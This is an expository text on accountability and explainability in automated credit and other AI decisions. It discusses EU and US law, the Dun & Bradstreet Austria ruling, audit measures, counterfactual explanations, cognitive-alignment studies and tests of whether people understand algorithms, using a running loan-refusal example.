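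| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions that use the output of certain high-risk systems and have such effects | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not in this article |
| US Regulation B | Refusals of credit, with or without software | The specific principal reasons | Not in this rule |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to the whole sequence. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects, but allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes such decisions must provide suitable safeguards.

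Lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears in recital 71, part of the regulation's non-binding preamble. The recital lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions it covers. Article 15, which is binding, requires only "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the EU's highest court did not rule on what that meant for a refused customer until 2025.

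Article 86 of the AI Act covers cases that the GDPR can miss, because it also applies when a person makes the final decision with the help of a system's output. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The AI Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk credit systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so a borrower who invoked it before then could expect a dispute over whether it applied.

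In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to list the principal reasons for a refusal. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Lenders generally list at most four reasons. The rule doesn't entitle the applicant to see the formula or to have somebody reconsider the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her obtain the credit bureau's file and dispute errors in it, so an applicant with a mixed-up file might have more success with the bureau than with the bank.

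French law requires more of public bodies. When one uses an algorithm to make a decision about someone, that person can ask for the data and its source, the settings and their weights as applied to the case, and the operations carried out. This information would cover much of what is in the bank's trace, but the law doesn't apply to private lenders.

Some legal scholars doubt that such rights help much, because people harmed by a decision usually want it changed more than they want it explained. In the mixed-up-file case, the explanation lets the applicant find the error, which could get the decision changed. If the missed payment was really hers, the same explanation would help her much less. She would have to argue that 30 points was too harsh, and she would need the bank's evidence about past borrowers to do that.

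### What the EU Court of Justice required

The dispute in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already given her, which was a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

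In October 2019, an Austrian court found that the information Dun & Bradstreet had given CK did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but when CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. The court had acted as a forum, asking questions and passing judgement in CK's favour, but Dun & Bradstreet still faced no consequences.

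She challenged the city's refusal in another court, which appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value given to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the information, the expert also wanted the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law.

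According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

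These requirements would rule out replying with the formula on the bank's website, because it isn't an intelligible account of her case, or with the clerk's kind letter about her new job, because it doesn't describe what the bank did. The bank would probably do better to write that it used her income, her payment record and her time in the job, that one missed payment took off 30 points, and that without the missed payment she would have scored 26 and got the loan.

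The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must give the information to the supervisory authority or court if it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data. That authority or court then weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person seeking the explanation may see. The ruling also bars national laws, such as the one Austria had, that exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

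If the bank's supplier keeps its formula secret, an authority could therefore examine all of it and let the applicant see only part. She would then have to rely on officials to check the rest, and how well they could do that would depend on their time and expertise.

The ruling built on an earlier one about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. In that case, the Court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving it relies heavily on it. As Mondaq's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes, the SCHUFA ruling did not determine how much information people could demand. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* addressed that question, but the Court of Justice does not decide the underlying dispute, so CK's case went back to Vienna. By then, more than five years had passed since the Austrian court first ruled in her favour.

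### Developer, bank and loan officer

The phone company refused CK's contract, but Dun & Bradstreet had the explanation. Many AI decisions are divided between parties in this way. In the loan example, a supplier might develop the formula, the bank might deploy it and the loan officer might operate it. Bovens uses the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of working out who contributed what, and describes four ways a forum can deal with it.

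The forum can hold the organization as a whole responsible, so it does not have to identify individuals. It can start with the most senior person, who answers to the outside world and then questions subordinates. It can pick any member to answer for everyone, though Bovens considers this appropriate only in special cases, such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate option. This is also the most demanding option, because the forum has to find out what each person did.

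A bank's head of lending can question the loan officer but not the supplier's engineers, unless the contract allows it. Kroll adds that software vendors often disclaim liability and that liability is hard to establish under product safety law. The applicant is therefore better off if the bank must answer to her for the whole decision and then recover what it can from the supplier.

Even a thorough reconstruction may not identify a single culprit. Kroll gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which self-destructed on its first flight in 1996, soon after a software routine crashed 37 seconds into the flight. The routine crashed because a number was too large for the format it was being converted to, and the backup computer failed in the same way. The rocket didn't need the routine after lift-off, but engineers had left it running in case of a brief launch delay. The direct losses were about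 $370 million. Investigators found the faulty calculation but spread responsibility across programmers, designers, testers and managers, any of whom might have caught the problem. Although no individual was directly responsible, the European Space Agency answered for the failure and changed its engineering practices.

The opposite danger is that an organization holds the nearest individual responsible. Kroll warns that companies often blame accidents with autonomous systems on "human error" even when the human had little meaningful control. The bank could use the loan officer's name in its trace the same way. If the officer saw only a score of −4 and a column of codes, the applicant can use the name to find a contact, but it isn't evidence that the officer caused the mistake. A fairer record would also name the people who approved the formula and chose the credit bureau, and state what each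 person had the authority to change.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that systems that learn from data create a responsibility gap that better records can't close. Suppose a neural network trained on old loans gives lower scores to people who apply after midnight. Nobody at the supplier wrote this rule, nobody at the bank knew of it, and the officer couldn't have guessed it. If people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control, then nobody seems to be responsible for the refusals.

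One reply is that people can have enough control over a system without predicting each output. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace this idea to Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who developed a theory of meaningful human control in connection with autonomous weapons. They drew on a theory that holds people morally responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. The bank chose the network, deployed it and could have tested whether the hour of an application affected the score. On this view, the bank must answer for using a system that responded to the hour when it should have responded to the applicant's finances.

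Meaningful human control is hard to turn into a standard. Liu and Xu acknowledge that it has no universally accepted definition, and describe it as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory. A bank can't use it to work out how many tests it must run before nobody is at fault for a hidden rule.

Kroll agrees that a rule a system learns from data escapes the scrutiny that engineers and policymakers give to rules they write. But his account suggests that a forum can still examine the results and separate acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones, even if nobody could have specified the right rule in advance. For example, a regulator can order the bank to stop applying the midnight penalty without having foreseen it.

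A law or contract can also make the bank answer for its scoring system whether or not anyone was at fault. This would give the applicant an explanation and a remedy, but not someone to blame. If the supplier and the bank had both tested the network carefully, there may be nobody who deserves blame. Such a gap in blame doesn't excuse an organization from answering. It is a stronger objection to punishing individuals, particularly an officer who had no way of discovering the rule.

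### Measuring whether anyone answers

Since accountability is a relationship, tests of the software alone can't measure it. An assessor can instead track what happens to the bank's decisions. Suppose the bank refuses 2,000 applicants in a year, 60 of them complain, and the bank reverses 15 refusals. An auditor then draws 100 refusals at random, reconstructs 90 from the records, and finds 9 of those wrong.

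| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed | 90 of 100 sampled refusals | 90% |
| Contested | 60 of 2,000 refusals | 3% |
| Reversed after a complaint | 15 of 60 complaints | 25% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 15 of an estimated 200 | 7.5% |

The estimate of 200 assumes that 10% of all refusals were wrong, as in the reconstructed sample. On that estimate, the bank has corrected less than a tenth of its mistakes, even though it could advertise that it upholds a quarter of complaints. Because the sample has only 90 cases, the number of wrong refusals could plausibly be between about 110 and 360, and the share corrected between 4% and 14%. The ten refusals that the auditor couldn't reconstruct may also have a higher error rate than the rest.

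The complaint figures are hard to interpret without the random sample. Few complaints may mean that the bank decides well, or that customers don't know they can complain. A high reversal rate may reflect a fair reviewer or careless first decisions. These rates also leave out delay, which mattered a great deal in CK's case.

Audits can also examine the people responsible for the software. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a proposal by Mökander and colleagues for separate audits of an organization's governance, its model and each application of that model. Under the proposal, governance records, such as who approved a system and which risks they waived, are themselves evidence. A governance audit of the bank could show who approved the 30 points and whether anyone had the authority to object. The number of audit findings is a poor measure on its own, because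 a stricter auditor will find more. The share of findings that the bank fixes by a set date is a better measure of whether the audit has consequences.

It is hard for outsiders to find out how lenders perform by these measures. Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B makes lenders publish how many refusals they reconsider or reverse, and only someone with access to the files can draw a random sample. The legal duties also concern what a company must tell people, so a lender can comply while correcting very few mistakes. With a lender's consent, researchers could test the whole process by submitting applications with a planted error, such as another person's missed payment, and recording how many errors the lender corrects and how long it takes. The results would probably overstate how well the lender serves its customers, since testers who know about the error will pursue it more persistently than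 most customers would.

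## What makes an explanation suit human understanding

The EU Court of Justice requires companies to explain automated credit decisions concisely and intelligibly, but its ruling does not settle what people find intelligible. Researchers who write about "cognitive alignment" pursue two goals. Some want the explanation to fit its readers, so that they can understand and use it with the knowledge and attention they have. Others want the system itself to reason as its user would, weighing the same factors in roughly the same way.

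A bank can explain a decision in a way people understand even if its system doesn't reason like a person. Suppose the system uses 500 decision trees that vote on each loan application, which is nothing like how a loan officer decides. If it refuses an applicant who missed a payment, the bank can rerun the application without the missed payment. If the trees then approve it, the bank can give the applicant a true and simple explanation, that the missed payment made the difference. Conversely, a program that copied a loan officer's reasoning exactly could still report it in codes that only the supplier understands.

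### How people explain things to each other

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain events to one another. He thought AI researchers had relied too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective, causal and social.

An explanation is contrastive if it gives the reason one thing happened instead of another. Someone who asks why the bank refused her a loan usually wants to know why it didn't approve her. But she may instead be comparing herself with a colleague who has the same income and years in the job and got a loan. Then she wants to know why the bank treated them differently, which her income can't explain.

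People also select among causes, and they tend to pick out something unusual. The refusal has many causes, including the pass mark of 20 and the fact that she applied at all, but those are the same for every applicant. Her missed payment is unusual. The bank's customers have missed 0.2 payments on average, so at most a fifth of them can have missed any.

Miller also found that causes make better explanations than statistics. The applicant learns little from hearing that many people with her score fail to repay, because that doesn't tell her what lowered her score. Explanation is also social, like a conversation in which the speaker adapts to what the listener already knows. If the applicant remembers the missed payment, she needs to hear how much it lowered her score, but if she has never heard of it, she mainly needs to hear that it is on her file.

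Giving only a few reasons also makes an explanation easier to keep in mind. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can hold only about four items in mind at once. American credit refusal letters generally list at most four reasons, which is within that limit. If the bank's model has three inputs, the letter can list them all, but if it has 200, someone has to choose which ones to include.

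These findings describe what people do, which isn't always what they should do. People select causes in biased ways, so a bank that copied their habits would copy their biases.

### Three routes to the same loan

A counterfactual explanation is contrastive because it states what would have had to be different for the output to change. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed that companies use such statements to explain automated decisions without revealing the model's internal workings. The applicant scored −4 and needed 20, and changing one input at a time gives three such explanations.

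| What would have had to differ | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment instead of one | 26 | Approved |
| An income of 88 instead of 40 | 20 | Approved |
| 15 years in the job instead of 3 | 20 | Approved |

There are also countless combinations, such as an income of 60 with ten years in the job. All of them are true of the formula, so the bank needs a criterion besides faithfulness to choose which to send.

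Most people would probably prefer the first. It replaces something unusual with something normal, whereas an income of 88 is twice the customer average. It also involves a single event that she can picture going differently.

Software needs a more exact rule. A common one is to find the approved application that is closest to the real one, with distance measured as

d = Σ |change in input i| ÷ sᵢ

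where sᵢ is the typical spread of input i among customers. If the spreads are 12 for income, 0.4 for missed payments and 4 for years in the job, the three distances are 4, 2.5 and 3. The missed payment wins. But if tenure varied more among the bank's customers, with a spread of 6 years, the distance for tenure would fall to 2 and the software would tell her about her job. Neither she nor the formula would have changed. The choice of distance is therefore as open to dispute as the choice of baseline for an attribution.

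The most useful answer depends on what she wants to do. The first is best for disputing a mistaken record. If the missed payment is hers, the other two at least concern things that could change, though she should treat them with caution. The figure of 88 applies only if her pay rises while she stays in her job. If she moved to a new employer for higher pay, her years in the job would drop to zero and she would need an income of 100.

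The best advice may be missing from the table. Suppose the credit bureau will delete the missed payment in six years. If she keeps the same job and pay, she will then score 38. To tell her this, the bank has to know how credit files work, which it can't learn from its formula. Any such advice also holds only until the formula changes. By October the bank had reduced the penalty for a missed payment to 5 points, and she would have passed without changing anything.

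People in different roles need different explanations. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) advise designers to decide first who needs an explanation, then what it should cover, and then how to deliver it. They distinguish developers, operators such as bankers, validators such as auditors, and subjects, the people a decision affects. They recommend counterfactuals for everyone except developers, who need to see the model's internal workings to repair it. Their paper is a design guide illustrated with an imagined case.

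Readers in the same role may also differ. Mahmud (2025) proposes in *Bridging Minds and Machines* that people will prefer an explanation of how a system reached its output when they are thinking concretely, and of why it did when they are thinking abstractly. If he is right, the best letter for an applicant could depend on her frame of mind when she opens it, which a bank is unlikely to know.

### MIND-X and the fake reviews

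A bank could instead ask its customers how they think about loans and build its explanations from their answers. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) turns this approach into a six-step method called MIND-X. The designers start with a classifier, then interview people to learn their mental model of the task, the internal picture they use to judge it. A language model drafts explanations in those terms. The designers then decide what the explanations should achieve, have a language model adapt the drafts to that goal and audience, and test the result on people.

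Naveed and colleagues demonstrated the method on fake product reviews. They interviewed ten people, all with university degrees, who thought aloud while judging real and fake reviews. The interviewees trusted short, plainly worded reviews that mentioned good and bad points. They distrusted long descriptions, contradictions, repeated urging to buy, and professional-looking photographs.

The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0. It had to classify each review as real or fake, name the cues it noticed, say how a person would perceive them, and explain how they affected the result. The researchers used a second instruction to turn its answer into a short message for shoppers. One message pointed out that the reviewer had described the same toy as a Christmas present for a daughter and a birthday present for a son.

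When 166 online shoppers compared the written explanations with a display that highlighted influential words, they generally preferred the written ones on all six qualities they rated, including ease of understanding. This is good evidence that people like the format. But the highlighted words came from a different classifier, so the shoppers weren't comparing two explanations of the same decision process. ChatGPT had also classified every review in the test correctly, so the study can't show how people would respond to a fluent justification of a wrong classification.

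Naveed and colleagues did not check whether the written explanations were faithful, so ChatGPT may have detected the fakes from the cues it named or from something else. They had designed the instructions to mirror people's reasoning, and the second instruction called for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". The interviewees' cues were also fallible. One interviewee said they had expected fake reviews to be long and polished but had learned otherwise. An explanation based on that expectation would feel right to people who share it and could strengthen their false belief.

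Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the problem and propose judging explanations by whether people can use them to check the system's decision procedure and by whether they connect the decision to evidence that people can assess for themselves. Their study covers only how people perceive the explanations. Some shoppers suggested combining short written reasons with a few highlighted words, which would at least let a reader find the passage that each reason referred to.

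### AI that thinks with the doctor

In medicine, some researchers want to change both the explanation and the system. Joseph and Kartheeban (2025), in *Cognitive alignment in cardiovascular AI*, ask why hospitals make so little use of heart-disease models with high reported accuracy, and they blame a poor match with the way doctors work. Their definition of cognitive alignment covers how a system reasons, presents information and interacts with the doctor.

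They divide it into five constructs:

- Narrative coherence means that the output tells a connected story. Instead of "risk = 0.87", the system names high cholesterol, too little exercise and a recent rise in blood pressure.
- Counterfactual reasoning lets the doctor ask what would happen if the patient stopped smoking or started taking statins.
- Progressive disclosure gives a summary first and more detail on request, which suits a doctor with little time.
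- Uncertainty communication shows how far the system's estimate could be wrong.
- Interactive collaboration lets the doctor question and correct the output.

Most of these concern the explanation, and a system could provide them without reasoning like a cardiologist. Joseph and Kartheeban themselves suggest having a language model write a narrative from the SHAP attributions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The doctor would read a familiar kind of narrative, even though XGBoost doesn't reason as a doctor does.

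Such a story can also present a correlation as a cause. If the doctor changes an input with a large attribution, the model's estimate may fall while the patient's real risk stays the same. A useful answer to "what if she takes statins?" requires evidence about how statins affect patients, which a model trained only to predict heart attacks may not have.

Joseph and Kartheeban also propose a Cognitive Alignment Index, but it scores five other qualities: comprehensibility, actionability, receptivity to feedback, awareness of context, and calibrated trust. A system's score would therefore not directly show which of the five constructs the system had. Hospitals would need to try the index before anyone could say whether a high score leads to better decisions.

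### Do people want AI that reasons like them?

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue for the more demanding goal of systems that reason as their users would with enough time and information, and that faithfully report this reasoning. They argue that some people and organizations won't let any other kind of system make high-stakes decisions for them. They don't claim that the systems they propose are always best.

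To find out what people want, they surveyed 150 people in the United States and excluded eight who had finished unusually fast or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI and were to assume all three were equally accurate. The first could not accurately say how it reached its output. The second could, but its reasoning might feel foreign. The third could too, and its designers had made it approach the problem as "a thoughtful, informed person" would.

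When Keswani and colleagues asked participants whether they could imagine any scenario in which they would prefer the human-like system, 86.6% said yes. One imagined scenario was enough for a yes, so the answers about 16 specific uses are more informative. A statistically significant majority chose the human-like system in only five of them, including advice on moral dilemmas, bail decisions and the choice of military targets. For software faults, investment risk and card fraud, participants leaned towards the system that explained its foreign reasoning. For weather forecasts and scheduling meetings, they leaned towards the system that couldn't explain itself, or had no preference.

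The survey also asked participants to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would increase their trust in an AI system when the stakes were low and when they were high. High stakes raised the rating of a clear explanation by 0.80 points and that of correcting the participant's own errors and biases by 0.76. The rating of deciding as the participant would rose by only 0.37, the smallest increase of the five. People facing a serious decision apparently want a system that they can understand and that avoids their mistakes, and one that closely copies their reasoning might repeat those mistakes.

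The wording may have favoured the human-like system, since "thoughtful" and "informed" are compliments and "foreign" is not. Many participants also seem to have wanted an explanation more than human-like reasoning. One participant, asked when they would prefer the human-like system, wrote, "I would prefer to know the process it used to come to the conclusion", which the system with foreign reasoning also offered. Two life-and-death examples, kidney allocation and car crashes, give better evidence on whether people want human-like reasoning itself. There, participants ranked human-like systems above machine-like ones even when both were easy to understand. However, the participants were Americans making hypothetical choices about systems they did not have to use.

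Keswani and colleagues also think that familiar reasoning is easier to understand, but they note that researchers have not tested this directly. It is also unclear how closely a system's reasoning has to match the user's. They cite a study of military medics who would delegate decisions to colleagues with a somewhat different tolerance for personal risk, but often not to a colleague who favoured patients from their own group. Similarly, a loan officer might accept a system that gave income a little more weight than she does, but reject one that considered an applicant's religion.

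### Learning a person's decision rules

A developer who wants a system to reason like a particular person must find out how that person reasons. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) try to infer this from choices between pairs of options. They use "cognitively faithful" to mean true to the person's thinking, not to the system's workings.

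Their method assumes two stages. The person first simplifies each piece of information with an editing rule, such as ignoring it or noting only whether it passes a threshold. She then adds up the results and compares the options. The probability that she chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = σ( Σ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)] ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here hᵢ is the editing rule for input i, and σ turns the difference between the totals into a probability. The method fixes the second stage in advance and learns the editing rules from the person's choices.

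Suppose a loan officer subtracts 2 points if an applicant has missed any payments, regardless of how many, adds 1 for at least two years in the job, and ignores income. The refused applicant scores −1, and a competing applicant with no missed payments and one year in the job scores 0. Given this difference of −1, the officer would choose the refused applicant about 27% of the time. An applicant with four missed payments and three years in the job would also score −1, although the bank's formula would score that applicant and the refused one 90 points apart. A formula that subtracts the same amount for each missed payment cannot reproduce the officer's rule.

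Cousins and colleagues tested the method on data from 55 people who had chosen which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. For one participant, the model suggested that having any dependents mattered a great deal, while a second dependent added little. The years of life a patient would gain mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The method can represent this because it lets one input affect the editing rule for another. It predicted this participant's choices with 78% accuracy, compared with 76% for logistic regression.

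The two methods had almost the same average accuracy across participants. Both reached 90% in the first group of 15 people, and in the second group of 40 the new method reached 90% and logistic regression 89%. This is evidence against the worry that human-like models must be less accurate. But because two quite different accounts of how people think predict their choices almost equally well, high accuracy can't confirm that people use the learned rules.

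Simulated decision-makers provided a better check, because Cousins and colleagues had written the decision rules and knew the right answer. For one that they describe in detail, the method recovered the thresholds, such as a bonus for patients who had waited more than six years. Real people do not always meet the method's conditions. For example, the order of two options sometimes affects their choice, though the method assumes it never does. Cousins and colleagues therefore describe their conditions as an ideal process that a person might prefer to follow. They have not yet tested whether users understand or trust the learned models.

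An officer's habits may also conflict with her ideal. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who says he values varied educational backgrounds but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. A system trained on his choices would copy this habit, despite his stated values. They suggest showing him the conflict and letting him decide whether to correct the model or his own decisions.

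### When the familiar answer is the wrong one

A system that reasons differently from its user may catch mistakes the user would miss. Suppose 1,000 applicants would fail to repay their loans, and a loan officer spots 900 of them. A system that copied her reasoning, mistakes included, would miss the same 100. An equally accurate system whose mistakes were unrelated to hers would catch about 90 of those 100. The survey assumes equal accuracy and compares the systems on their own rather than as checks on a person, so its comparison leaves out this difference.

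Keswani and colleagues accept that unfamiliar methods can detect human errors, but they also cite evidence that combining people with AI does not always help. The officer benefits from the second system only if she can tell when it is right, and unfamiliar reasoning makes that harder. The case for human-like reasoning is therefore strongest where a system stands in for someone who has chosen how to decide, as in kidney allocation. A bank that wants a second opinion would do better with a different method and an explanation the officer can follow.

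When an explanation fits how people think, they can also fail to notice that it is false, or true but misleading. Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that its average customer has spent six years in their job and she has spent only three. Both figures are correct, and she would probably accept the reason because lenders are known to care about job stability. But her short tenure accounts for only 6 of the 32 points between her and the average applicant, and she would still have been refused with an average tenure.

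The letter is plausible, and testing whether the applicant understood it would not reveal the problem. Someone has to run the formula again to find it. Naveed and colleagues argue that an explanation can help people make sense of a decision without being faithful to the model. That may be true for a shopper who only wants help judging a review, since she can look at the review herself. But the applicant can't see the formula at work, and she might spend years in a job she dislikes because of the letter.

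The bank can avoid this by first working out which reasons are true of the decision and large enough to matter, and only then picking the ones that suit the reader. MIND-X starts from the reader's own concepts, so a bank that used it would need to check each explanation against the model before sending it. If interviews showed that customers and loan officers all expected job stability to matter most, either their expectation is wrong or the formula gives tenure too little weight, and the bank could use its past loans to find out which.

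## Testing whether people understand

Even if a bank's letters to its customers are accurate and use familiar terms, the bank still has to find out whether customers understand them. It can ask them, or give them a task they should be able to do only if they understand. Roughly from easiest to hardest, a customer can say that she understands the system, predict its output, say what would change the output, or detect its errors.

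### From a rating to a test

Ratings are the easiest to collect. The bank asks the applicant how strongly she agrees, from 1 to 5, that she knows how it decides on loans, and averages the answers of many customers. It doesn't check her belief against the formula, so she might well answer 5 if she had received the clerk's kind letter about her new job.

In forward simulation, a participant sees the details of new applications and predicts the bank's decisions. Her score is the share of her predictions that match the system's output, even when that output is unreasonable. The score means little without a baseline. If the bank approves 80% of the test applications, someone who always answers "approved" scores 80%. With equal numbers of approvals and refusals, guessing scores 50% on average. But a guesser still has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 right, so experimenters need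 many questions or many people.

The choice of test applications also matters. Suppose the applicant has concluded that the bank refuses everyone who has missed a payment and approves everyone else.

| Test application | Score | Bank's decision | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 44, none missed, 6 years in job | 34 | Approved | Approved |
| Income 40, one missed, 3 years in job | −4 | Refused | Refused |
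| Income 100, one missed, 3 years in job | 26 | Approved | Refused |
| Income 20, none missed, 3 years in job | 16 | Refused | Approved |

If the test contained only applications like the top two, she would get full marks despite misunderstanding the formula. Applications like the bottom two would reveal her mistake.

In counterfactual simulation, a person has to reverse a decision by changing one input. The experimenter shows her an application and its result, then runs her altered version through the system to see whether the result changes. For the applicant who scores 16, either an income of 28 or five years in the job would be enough. Knowing that missed payments count against people doesn't help, because this applicant has none. The person taking the test has to know roughly how much each input counts and how far the application is from the pass mark.

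Researchers test error detection by planting mistakes. *Measures for explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) describes a glitch detector task, in which people look for things that seem wrong in an explanation. The bank could also hide ten wrong decisions among 90 correct ones for customers to find. The score would then have to account for false alarms, because a customer who objected to all 100 decisions would find every wrong one without understanding anything.

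In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) point out that people can often predict a system that performs well without knowing how it works internally, but may need that knowledge to detect its errors. For example, a loan officer who knows that the software favours applicants likely to repay could predict most of its decisions, but might not notice if it began counting closed accounts as missed payments.

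Success on one test of understanding doesn't guarantee success on another, and Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one. They cite a study in which people who drew better diagrams of a system did not predict its behavior better. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even incorrect.

### Why people think they understand

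People sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems, according to the psychological research that Hoffman and colleagues review. Asking people to rate their own understanding can't detect this, because those who overestimate it will also rate it too highly. Learners also use what psychologists call knowledge shields, arguments that protect a simple but misleading view from contrary evidence. For example, if the applicant hears that the bank approved a colleague with a missed payment, she may explain this away by deciding that he must know somebody there.

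A vague theory is also hard to disprove. When Popowski and colleagues asked people how an algorithm had ranked some social media posts, one thought it "had something to do with views, retweets, date posted" and certain politicians. Many others listed several factors without saying how they combined. People can use a theory like this to explain almost any ranking afterwards, but not to predict one. An applicant's belief that the bank looks at "my income, my record and my job" has the same problem. Popowski and colleagues suspect that such fragments make people overconfident, although many of their participants said they were unsure.

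One remedy is to ask people to explain the system in their own words, which can show them the gaps in their understanding. Researchers can score an explanation by splitting it into separate statements and comparing them with an expert's. Hoffman and colleagues divide a short explanation of a car's cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations between them and six complete statements. For the loan, the expert's list might have five statements: one for the effect of each input, one for the bank adding the effects together, and one for the pass mark. A customer whose explanation included two of them would score 40% for completeness. Researchers should count false statements separately, because they don't lower the completeness score.

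This takes much longer than a rating. Hoffman and colleagues suggest doing it with a representative group of 10 to 12 people. If those with better explanations also do better at the main task, later studies can measure performance alone.

### What questionnaires measure

Questionnaires remain useful for finding out how people experience an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues provide two with nearly identical content. The Explanation Goodness Checklist has seven yes-or-no items for researchers who did not build the system. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale has seven statements that users rate from 1 to 5 after working with the system. These cover, for example, whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete and is useful for the user's goals. The items come from earlier research on explanation, which is a reason to think they cover the right topics, but people who agree with "I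 know how the tool works" may still be mistaken.

They also offer a checklist of reasons for wanting an explanation. A user can tick, for example, that the system surprised her, that she wants to know what it will do next, or that she wants to know why it did not decide differently. A bank could use the answers to choose what to explain before testing whether the explanation works.

Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach criticize the satisfaction scale in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* for asking whether an explanation is complete, since people don't always want a complete one. Their questionnaire uses the same items to measure how much transparency people perceive and how much they need. A user rates from 1 to 7 whether it "seems" transparent to her how a product works, and whether it "should be". If customers rate the bank's use of personal data 3 for perception and 6 for need,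 they need more transparency than they perceive. If they rate its arithmetic 3 for both, they may not want to hear more about it.

Hein and colleagues tested 21 candidate items on 191 people, who rated their washing machine, YouTube and an AI chatbot. They kept ten items, on topics such as how the product works, why it behaves as it does, what personal data it uses and how far to trust it. Twenty-three professionals in product design and usability evaluated the scales, and 73 people took part in a laboratory study with a robot.

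In the study of 191 people, the candidate items had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 for perception and 0.97 for need. Alpha measures how consistently people answer a set of related questions, and its maximum is 1. People can answer consistently and still be wrong. If every customer believed the clerk's letter, for example, their answers might agree closely and produce a high alpha. Hein and colleagues say that their scales do not measure whether people have an accurate mental model, and that researchers need knowledge questions to measure that.

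Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, developed a similar scale, TOROS, for people who watch robots. They started with 64 statements and used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose responses rise and fall together. They found three groups, which they named illegibility, explainability and predictability. One statement is that it is difficult to tell what the robot will do next.

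Angelopoulos and colleagues tested TOROS, a scale for rating how transparent a robot is, in English, German and Italian. When they changed a robot's transparency, its TOROS ratings changed more than its ratings for trust and acceptance, which suggests that the scale measures something more specific than a good impression. A reviewer worried that the statements about illegibility might group together only because most of them are negatively worded. The researchers therefore tested a model that grouped the statements by wording, and it fitted the answers poorly.

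All the participants watched videos online, so the scale still needs testing with people in the same room as a robot. Its predictability items also measure only whether viewers feel able to predict what the robot will do. To test whether they can, an experimenter could pause the video, ask viewers what the robot will do next, and compare their answers with the rest of the video.

### Predicting complex algorithms

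In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published large, influential experiments on whether people benefit from seeing how a model works. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) recounts the surprising result that explanations were ineffective and could even make people worse at noticing the model's mistakes. For example, a loan officer who sees every weight in the formula might focus on the arithmetic and miss that someone had typed an income of 400 instead of 40.

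Popowski and colleagues tested whether people could predict what an algorithm would do without an explanation. They proposed that people can do so if and only if the algorithm meets three conditions. It must be available, meaning the idea behind it comes readily to mind in that setting. It must be compact, so that people can think of it as a single idea. It must also be aligned, meaning the person and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way. The amount of computation is not one of the conditions.

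They built 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X and classified each one in advance.

| What the algorithm puts at the top | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Posts with the most likes | None |
| Extremely toxic posts, as scored by a deep-learning model | None |
| Posts where commas make up most of the punctuation | Available |
| Well-written or badly written posts, depending on the number of likes | Compact |
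| Posts with the most likes, after the addition of random noise | Aligned |

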